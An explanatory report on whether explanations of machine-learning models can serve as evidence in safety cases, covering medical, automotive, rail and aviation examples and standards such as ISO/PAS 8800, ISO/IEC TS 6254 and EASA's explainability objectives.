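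Counting features also tests only one kind of robustness. It can check whether the network relies too heavily on a single feature, which is part of how Jia and colleagues define robustness. But even when the count is high, small errors in many sensors at once could reverse a prediction. Jia and colleagues suggest that a distance that accounts for the size of the changes would be a better basis for a robustness score.

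The safety argument uses these counterfactuals only as evidence of robustness, but they may be more useful as a source of questions about the model. In the first and third, the patient has completed a spontaneous breathing trial but has a spontaneous breathing rate of zero, which makes sense only if the two entries come from different times. The patient is also still receiving 100% oxygen, yet the network predicts readiness for extubation. Doctors would normally want the oxygen level to be much lower before extubation, and the weaning checklist includes oxygen level. A reviewer should therefore test the network on real patients who are receiving high levels of oxygen.

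### What Jia and colleagues concede

Jia and colleagues mark the robustness claim as unfinished because one patient is not enough to support it. They say that their evidence doesn't justify using the network in a hospital, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. Nobody had used the network in practice, so its benefit to clinicians was still hypothetical.

They also accept two broader limits, and conclude that explanations contribute to safety assurance but can't provide it alone. The first limit is that there is no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods, which makes it hard to justify choosing one over another. The second is that explanations describe what a model does without showing that it should do it, so clinicians have to make that judgement. Developers must also generate new explanations whenever the model changes.

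### A pattern with a claim about faithfulness

The missing claim about faithfulness appears in a reusable argument that Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, designed for safety-critical systems. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Three further claims support it:

- **Right method.** The explanation provides the type of information the audience needs, and is faithful enough to the model for that purpose.
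- **Right context.** It reaches the right people, in the right setting and at the right time. A clinician may need an explanation with every diagnosis, but a car may need to produce one only after an incident.
- **Right format.** The audience can understand it.

Ward and Habli want separate evidence on whether an explanation satisfies its users, is faithful and is relevant. For the ventilator network, clinicians' agreement with the ranking would support the claim of relevance, but the claim of faithfulness would still need its own evidence. The pattern would let an assessor see if that evidence was missing.

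Ward and Habli's worked example is a DeepMind system that detects eye disease with two neural networks. The first turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the second uses only that map to recommend a diagnosis and referral. The map serves as the explanation, so the example does not use a post-hoc one. Clinicians can compare the map with the scan, and they know that the second network received nothing else. Ward and Habli therefore consider the explanation faithful by definition, although neither network is interpretable on its own.

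This design avoids the hardest part of the argument, which is showing that an explanation such as a heat-map represents the model's calculation. The tissue map is part of the calculation, though it doesn't show how the second network reaches a diagnosis from it. The example therefore supports building systems with readable intermediate steps more than explaining finished ones. Ward and Habli leave the question of whether practitioners can apply the pattern to later work.

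### Where explanations fit among other evidence

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sorts the evidence for a safety case into four categories:

1. direct measurement of the system's failure rate
2. evaluation of weaknesses in the model that could cause failures
3. measures that catch or limit errors during operation
4. measures during design, such as better training data

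The first category is closest to the safety claim itself. Let A be the assumptions about where the system operates, such as city streets by day, and let G be what it must guarantee, such as detecting every pedestrian within a certain distance. The measured failure rate is

λ = (number of inputs that satisfy A but violate G) / (number of inputs that satisfy A)

and the system is acceptable if 1 − λ exceeds an agreed limit. The difficulty is that low failure rates take a great deal of testing to establish. If a system passes n independent, representative tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a miss, and nobody knows exactly which tests would represent real streets.

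Burton therefore wants other evidence to make the "leap of faith" from test results to real failure rates as small as possible. He places explanations in the second category, alongside robustness tests and studies of how errors are distributed, but warns that explanations may not directly measure properties that lead to errors. They can complement other analyses, for instance when engineers use heat-maps to look for a common cause among images that the model got wrong.

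In the ventilator case, the explanations likewise belong mainly to the second category, and the decision to exclude some patients is a design measure. The case contains almost nothing in the first category. The AUC of 0.923 does not give a failure rate, such as how often the network would recommend removing a tube too early. Burton makes a similar point about summary scores, because one type of error can be much more dangerous than another. A deployment decision would need the rates of premature and late predictions at the hospital's planned threshold, which the explanations cannot supply.

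### SAFEXPLAIN: cars, trains and satellites

SAFEXPLAIN was an EU project that ran from October 2022 into 2025. Six partners, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, developed methods and software for using deep learning in safety-critical systems. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* introduces the approach and describes a lack of systematic ways to build explanations into the development of such systems.

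The project produced a safety lifecycle, a set of steps for preparing data, training a model and running it. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, relevant organisations had assessed it positively by March 2024. The partners also designed system architectures for three levels of responsibility for the learned component. At the lowest level, the component only adds information relevant to safety. At the next, it helps manage safety, and at the highest it performs the safety function itself.

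Each industry had its own case study. The car case was about assisted braking. AIoDP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes the railway case, in which cameras and neural networks locate people and obstacles on the track and near the train doors. In the space case, a spacecraft approaches a satellite by estimating the satellite's position and orientation from camera images. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) also published catalogues of scenarios for testing each application.

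Explanations had a role during development. *EXPLib*, a software library from RISE, the Swedish research institute in the project, links existing explanation methods to steps in the safety lifecycle. These links give developers a reason for producing each explanation and a place to record it, but they do not make the explanations more faithful, so each one still needs testing on the model in question.

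### Explanations and monitors during operation

SAFEXPLAIN's main question at run time was whether to trust a prediction. CORDIS lists three reasons not to: the input differs from the training data, as when a system trained only on people is shown a dog; the model is unreliable even on familiar inputs; or the input contains too little information, as when two objects overlap so much that the camera can't separate them.

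To address these problems, the project's software, which SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released as DLLib, runs a model on altered copies of an image that should all get the same answer, and looks for unusual inputs, outputs and internal signals. It also combines the predictions of several models and includes a simpler surrogate as an alternative to a deep network.

Most of these checks are monitors rather than explanations. A warning that an image looks unusual can make a car slow down without showing why the detector missed someone. The warning may be enough, since nobody has time to study a heat-map before the car brakes.

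Engineers can judge a monitor by the share of dangerous errors it catches, which Burton calls diagnostic coverage. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a monitor catches 90% of the misses in time, the combined system misses one in 10,000. Engineers also have to measure false alarms, because unnecessary braking is itself a hazard.

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes a framework in which readable surrogates also serve as monitors, checking the parts of a driving system and providing a fallback when something unexpected happens.

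A surrogate with high fidelity is a good explanation but a poor monitor, because it repeats the model's mistakes. The rule "outline, and head or legs" reproduces the pedestrian detector perfectly, so it would also give no alarm for the person with the umbrella. A second detector that uses radar would be more likely to detect the person.

The published results from SAFEXPLAIN's final demonstration are brief. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN*, an account by the partner that led the space case, describes a simulated approach to a satellite, with sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate disturbances to the model. The system detected every anomaly the team introduced, but AIKO does not report how many there were or how often the system raised false alarms. Even if it detected ten out of ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such anomalies, at 95% confidence. The demonstration also tested the monitoring system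 as a whole, so it does not show how much the explanations contributed.

insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes an earlier version of the demonstration, in which the learned component influenced decisions but did not make them alone. Much of the safety in such a system comes from its architecture, which would limit the damage from a wrong prediction even if nobody could explain it.

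### Safety cases from 2025 and 2026

The safe.trAIn project on driverless regional trains produced an example safety case for a learned component that detects obstacles on the track. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes how the team started from a list of known problems with machine learning, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) sets out the method, which aims to demonstrate systematically that each problem is absent. The team divides each problem into more specific goals and gives each goal a checkable requirement.

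"Lack of explainability" is one of many concerns on the list, and the team addresses it with explainability evaluations during training and verification. These evaluations can support the safety argument only if a requirement states what they have to show. A requirement that engineers produce heat-maps for 500 images would be easy to check but almost worthless. A better one might be that removing the background never changes the detector's decision about an obstacle by more than a stated amount.

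Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the project could not show it had dealt with some concerns, including the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliable behaviour in rare situations, and uncertainty in the model's predictions. Any of these three could cause a train to miss an obstacle, and good explainability results would not compensate for them. Fraunhofer reports that the technical inspection organisations in the project prepared a conceptual assessment, which falls short of approving a train for service.

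Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer templates for a wider range of systems, including generative AI. They list seven families of evidence, which can overlap: empirical, mechanistic (about a model's internal workings), comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based. They also point out that a supplier may update a model without the system owner's control. An explanation of the old version would then no longer support the safety case, and the owner might not know.

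### The case that assurance needs explanations

The main argument for explanations is that the test data can have the same gaps as the training data. If every pedestrian in both sets is at a zebra crossing, a detector that responds only to crossings can pass every test. More images from the same source would not reveal the fault, but an attribution that highlights the crossing might, and running the detector once with the crossing erased would confirm it.

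Explanations can also reveal dangerous cases that nobody has photographed. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 appears to the camera only as an outline. A random sample of 10,000 pedestrians would have about a 37% chance of including no such person, but a counterfactual search would find the problem from a single picture of a fully visible person.

Investigators cannot learn from a failure rate what caused a particular accident. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, notes that some projects need to explain accidents for legal reasons. In others, no accident is acceptable, and predicting the model's behaviour in advance may take priority. Burton adds that a lack of explainability can limit engineers' ability to find causes and to design measures that catch errors. If engineers know that a detector relies on crossings, they can collect different training images instead of guessing at a fix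 from the failure rate alone.

These arguments show that explanations can be useful, but not that every safety case needs them. Engineers can also look for shortcuts by systematically varying the background, and find causes by testing changes to the data. The argument for explanations is strongest when there are more possible faults than engineers can test and an explanation helps them decide which to test first. It also depends on someone noticing the clue in the explanation, which participants in the study of dog classifiers often failed to do without a warning.

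### The case that testing, monitoring and design suffice

The opposing view is that safety depends on what the system does, whatever happens inside the model. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) describes a railway system built on this principle. A neural network analyses camera images and proposes, for example, that the track is free. An independent controller checks the proposal against rules about the track's geometry, such as its gauge and curvature. Safety relies only on the controller, so nobody has to justify how the network works. The company reports that a proof of concept demonstrated the approach's reliability.

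This solution works very well where simple rules can recognise every dangerous output. Rails are a fixed distance apart, which makes many errors easy to detect. Pedestrians have no fixed geometry, and a rule that could recognise every missed pedestrian would itself have to detect pedestrians. Even on a railway, the engineers must show that the rules cover each hazard, because correctly spaced rails in the network's output do not prove that there is no obstacle between them.

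Where no such controller is possible, engineers can try to measure reliability instead. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a classifier is wrong on a random input from its real use. Their method works for any trained classifier. It combines an operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur, with tests of how the model behaves around them. In outline, the estimate is

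probability of error = Σ_c p_c · u_c

where c runs over small regions of the input space, p_c is the probability that an input falls in region c, and u_c is the probability that the model is wrong there.

An inaccurate profile makes the result inaccurate. Suppose the detector misses every pedestrian visible only as an outline, and one in 10,000 of the others. If outline-only pedestrians make up 1% of those the car meets, the detector misses about one pedestrian in 100. If the profile wrongly puts them at 0.01%, the estimated miss rate is one in 5,000. Dong and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor such key quantities. Monitoring could help correct the profile once the car is in use, but people would already be at risk.

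An explanation can show the engineers that this group needs its own region in the estimate, but it cannot supply the missing frequency. For that, they would have to count how often cameras see pedestrians with their heads and legs hidden. If nobody can count these cases reliably, the safer choice is to add a sensor that does not depend on those cues, or to restrict where the car may drive.

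## What safety standards and regulators ask of explanations

Standards and regulators can require explanations in a safety case or accept them as optional evidence. They can also ask developers to show that the explanations are faithful. Europe's aviation regulator wants developers to provide explanations and ensure that they are valid, but its guidance does not specify how to check this. In the car industry, a published example of the new AI safety standard uses no explanations in its argument that a stop-sign detector is safe.

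### How three car standards divide the work

The three main standards deal with different causes of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software, such as a damaged memory chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are unsafe because of limits in what they can sense or decide (Visage Technologies, *What ISO/PAS 8800 Means for AI Safety in Autonomous Industrial Vehicles*). ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024).

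The pedestrian detector illustrates what each of the three standards covers. If a memory fault changed the outline's weight from 2 to 0, the score could never exceed 1 and the alarm would never sound. ISO 26262 covers this kind of fault. When the detector misses the person with the umbrella behind the parked car, nothing has broken, so ISO 21448 applies. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the training behind such a miss, for example whether the images included enough people whose heads and legs were hidden.

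According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 covers properties of AI systems that can support a claim that no unreasonable risk remains. The document does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, so developers still have to choose and justify their evidence.

### A stop-sign detector without explanations

For BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, worked through an example for a self-driving car. A neural network looks for traffic signs in each camera frame, draws a box around each one and names its type. The analysis starts from how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. It then considers the car's speed, its braking distance and the number of frames in which the network has to see a sign. This leads to the following requirements:

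| Property | Required level |
|---|---|
| Detecting stop signs | Correct in 95% of frames with a stop sign within 80 metres |
| Avoiding false detections | More than 99% probability per frame |
| Locating stop signs | Within 1.2 metres of the true position |
| Mean average precision | At least 0.90 |
| Robustness | The same precision in varying rain, fog, glare and light, and with hidden or damaged signs |

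Mean average precision is a score that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit.

Much of the evidence concerns data. The developers had about 52,000 images of 43 types of German road sign. The car was meant for the UK, so they removed images of signs that British roads do not use. They trained the labellers and checked random samples of their work. The images also had to cover every realistic combination of conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. That is about 30 images per combination on average, or less than one for each type of sign. Some conditions, such as heavy rain, had too few images, so the developers added synthetic ones.

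They then trained many networks, kept those that met the requirements, and chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team assembled the verification images, which included difficult cases such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The chosen network's precision stayed at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins suggests limiting the conditions in which the car may operate if its network does not work well enough in thicker fog.

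The argument rests on data checks, performance scores and robustness tests. Hawkins does not use explanations at any step, and none of the requirements he quotes from ISO/PAS 8800 mentions them. The standard may still cover explanations, because the example leaves out some of its requirements and Visage Technologies lists limited explainability among the challenges that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses.

Explanations would be naturally suited to one of the quoted requirements, which is that verification must give confidence that the AI system has no unintended functions or properties. Suppose the stop-sign network learned to associate stop signs with the right of the picture, because German traffic keeps right. Test images from the same collection would not reveal this, but attributions that repeatedly highlighted the right-hand edge might. An engineer could confirm it by moving a sign to the left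 and running the network again.

Explanations would be less useful for another weakness, which comes from measuring accuracy per frame. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs, each visible for the same number of frames. A network that detects 95 of the signs in every frame and never detects the other five is correct in 95% of frames, but the car may fail to stop at those five. Hawkins expects the car's decision system to combine evidence from several frames, which helps when the misses are scattered but not when the network misses the same sign in every frame. Counting misses per sign would reveal the problem. Attributions could then help engineers find what the five signs have in common.

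### Industry in general

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which covers functional safety and AI across industries, sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle Class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to cover what those standards do not, and no adequate set of methods is known for Class III. A deep network that detects pedestrians would belong to Class II at best, because nobody can write a complete specification for it.

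The report discusses transparency and explainability as one risk factor among several, such as the level of automation. Because it is a technical report, it provides information and sets no requirements. A developer can cite it as a reason for using explanations but would not breach it by leaving them out.

Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. The requirements could make a difference because they would give assessors something to check. ISO and IEC were still developing it in 2025, so anyone who plans to rely on it should first check its current status and wording.

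### Aviation: explanations for engineers and for pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes much further. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, describes explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system. Its definition calls for "understandable, reliable, and relevant" information about how the system produces its results.

EASA separates two audiences. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need detailed information about the model, and they usually have time to study it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff need information that helps them with the task at hand. The paper has 19 objectives for explainability:

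| Objectives | Audience | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Engineers, authorities, investigators | Identify who needs explanations and why, then document suitable methods |
| EXP-04 to EXP-08 | Engineers, authorities, investigators | Report confidence, monitor inputs and outputs, and record the results |
| EXP-09 | Engineers, authorities, investigators | Record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
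| EXP-10 to EXP-16 | Users in operation | Decide which outputs need explaining, and make explanations clear, relevant, well timed and suitably detailed |
| EXP-17 | Users in operation | Ensure that each explanation is valid |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Users in operation | Train users to respond to warnings, and tell them about unsafe conditions |

Many of these objectives do not require post-hoc explanations. A warning that the camera image is outside the planned conditions counts towards EXP-05, and a flight recorder counts towards EXP-09, though neither shows why a network gave a particular output. EASA therefore uses "explainability" broadly enough to include the run-time monitors that made up much of the SAFEXPLAIN project.

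Post-hoc methods are mainly relevant to EASA's objective EXP-03. EASA mentions saliency maps and local approximations as possible methods for image networks, but calls the list illustrative. The list comes from a joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. Under EXP-03, explanations should help to clarify how inputs lead to outputs, find remaining bias and show that there is no unintended behaviour. A saliency map that hardly depends on the network's weights would be of little use for any of these purposes, but the objective includes no test that would rule out such a map.

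Developers often compress a trained network before moving it to the aircraft's computer, and Cima and colleagues stress that it must not lose its performance guarantees in the move. EASA expects no change to the documented explanation methods when only the computer platform changes. However, an attribution calculated on the original network may not describe the compressed one, so a cautious developer would repeat at least some of the faithfulness tests on the final version.

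### What pilots need, and when

The need for explanations in operation depends on how much the system does. EASA sees no need for new explanations when AI only improves the information on a display. They become necessary when the AI recommends an action, such as diverting to another airport, or carries out actions under a pilot's supervision. A fully autonomous flight has no user to receive explanations, but engineers and investigators would still need their own.

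The timing of an explanation also matters. If a system can lower the landing gear by itself, EASA wants the crew to know before it does so, because the gear affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may be useful only afterwards. Developers also have to balance an explanation's detail against the effort of reading it.

EASA expects explanations to contribute to users' trust, but recognises that some, such as a warning that the system is malfunctioning, should reduce it. A developer who measured only whether pilots trusted the system could therefore miss a problem like the one in the hospital trial, where some clinicians followed a biased model despite its heat-maps. EXP-12 has the better goal of letting users judge from the explanation whether a decision is appropriate. To test this, a developer would have to show pilots some wrong recommendations and count how many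 they reject.

### One sentence on validity

EXP-17 comes closest to requiring faithfulness. The developer should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output that matters to the user's task. EASA also lists validity among five attributes meant to make explainability measurable. The paper suggests ways to comply for the other attributes, sometimes at length, but suggests none for validity and does not define the word.

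The missing definition matters because an explanation can be valid in more than one sense. Suppose a system recommends diverting to another airport and gives a storm at the destination as the reason. The storm is real and would justify the diversion, but the model responded to a low fuel reading, so the explanation is sound as an argument but unfaithful to the model. If the fuel sensor is faulty, the explanation gives the pilot no reason to check it, and the pilot may later trust the system and divert unnecessarily when there is no storm.

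In EASA's paper, evidence that a model has learned its task properly is a precondition for explainability, so EASA does not rely on explanations to make up for an uncertain model. The paper has a separate category of measures for the risk that remains when nobody can fully understand the model. For supervised learning, which covers most current image networks, EASA will initially accept AI only outside the two most critical levels of aircraft equipment, however convincing the heat-maps are.

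### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the proposal contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, acceptable ways to comply with them, and guidance. EASA drew it up in response to the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the elements of the proposed framework.

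The main change is therefore that explainability is moving from an exploratory paper towards regulation, which could eventually make an objective like EXP-17 much harder to ignore. The rules are not final, though. The public consultation was due to last three months, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, meant to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules, would follow in 2026. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not mention the publication of a second one.

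EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments were due by 12 August 2026, and EASA's consultation page still lists the document as "Proposed Issue 3".

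Explanations used before approval and after accidents matter more when automation leaves no pilot present to question a decision. An unfaithful explanation can then no longer mislead a pilot during the flight, but there is also no pilot who might catch an error.

EASA's summaries of the two drafts do not describe a method for checking faithfulness. The conference paper suggests questions that aviation authorities could ask a developer about topics such as data, robustness and monitoring in service. Explanations are mentioned once, in a question about how the developer has addressed the human role. An authority would have to add its own question to find out whether an explanation was correct.

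### The test that was missing in 2021

Specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF wrote in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) that there were no concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation of a model is correct. They suggested either reconstructing the causes of the model's behaviour or attaching a measure of confidence to each explanation.

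They see two uses for explanations in certification: giving the authority confidence in a system and helping people operate it. The explanation people need depends on who is in control. After an accident with a fully autonomous system, investigators need to find the cause and work out which other situations could trigger the same failure. Someone who suddenly has to take over needs to know what went wrong and what to do, and details of the model's reasoning may only slow them down. But a doctor reviewing a diagnosis needs to know why the model chose it.

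Tests such as infidelity and weight randomisation existed by 2021, but they can only expose certain bad explanations. Certification also needs an agreed claim to test and an agreed limit on the error, which these tests do not supply.

The most relevant later document is ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in September. It gives guidance on explainability for all kinds of AI systems and has a clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. It also defines behavioural accuracy as how well the outcomes an explanation suggests match the system's actual decisions. This is close to the fidelity of a surrogate and has the same weakness, because the misleading zebra-crossing rule would score well on it.

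The specification's distinction between a rationale and a justification would help to clarify EXP-17. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification only has to be sufficient to support it. In the diversion example, the fuel reading is the rationale and the storm is a justification. An explanation may express either, so it can meet the definition without being faithful. For end users, the specification allows explanations to favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. The contents list of the 2025 ISO/IEC draft includes warnings about confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. These problems are more dangerous when an explanation is easy to follow but wrong.

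Behavioural accuracy can also favour the wrong explanation if an evaluator only counts matches. For the pedestrian detector, we can subtract the attributions of the removed cues from the original score of 3 and predict an alarm if the result is above 2.5. The table compares these predictions with the detector's decisions for all seven removals:

| Attribution | Correct predictions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
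| Leave-one-out (2, 0, 0) | 6 of 7 | Predicts an alarm when head and legs are hidden, but there is none |
| Shapley (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 5 of 7 | Predicts no alarm when only the head or only the legs are hidden, but there is one |
| Weighted average (2, 1/3, 1/3) | 7 of 7 | None |

Leave-one-out scores higher than Shapley, but its one error would lead someone relying on it to believe that the car will brake for the pedestrian with the umbrella when it will not. Shapley's two errors would only make an engineer too cautious. A safety requirement should therefore limit false predictions of an alarm separately from other errors, as Hawkins does for missed signs and false detections.

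TS 6254 provides useful terms and a place in the development process for evaluating explanations. It only partly fills the gap identified in 2021, because a general guide cannot specify which errors matter for a particular brake or aircraft, or how many are acceptable.

### Binding rules, guidance and drafts

The word "shall" in an ISO document marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the document, but it does not make the document law. A law, contract or approval process can still make a standard compulsory for a particular project.

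| Document | Status | Binding in itself? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Published standards | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Published specification | No |
| BSI stop-sign example (2025) | Illustration | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Technical report without requirements | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development in 2025 | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | Published guidance | No |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 (2024) | Guidance | No |
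| EASA NPA 2025-07 (2025) | Proposed rules and guidance | No |
| EASA Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 (2026) | Draft guidance | No |
| *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) | White paper | No |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Law | Yes, but its high-risk requirements reach certified aircraft through aviation rules |

Guidance can still affect an approval, because EASA says it may refer to the concept paper in an individual certification project. A developer could then have to show how the system meets EXP-17. Because there is no official method, the developer would need to propose a definition of validity, a test and an acceptable error, preferably agreeing these with EASA before building the explanations. For the diversion system, the test could change the fuel reading and the weather report separately, and check whether the stated reason matches the input that changes the recommendation.
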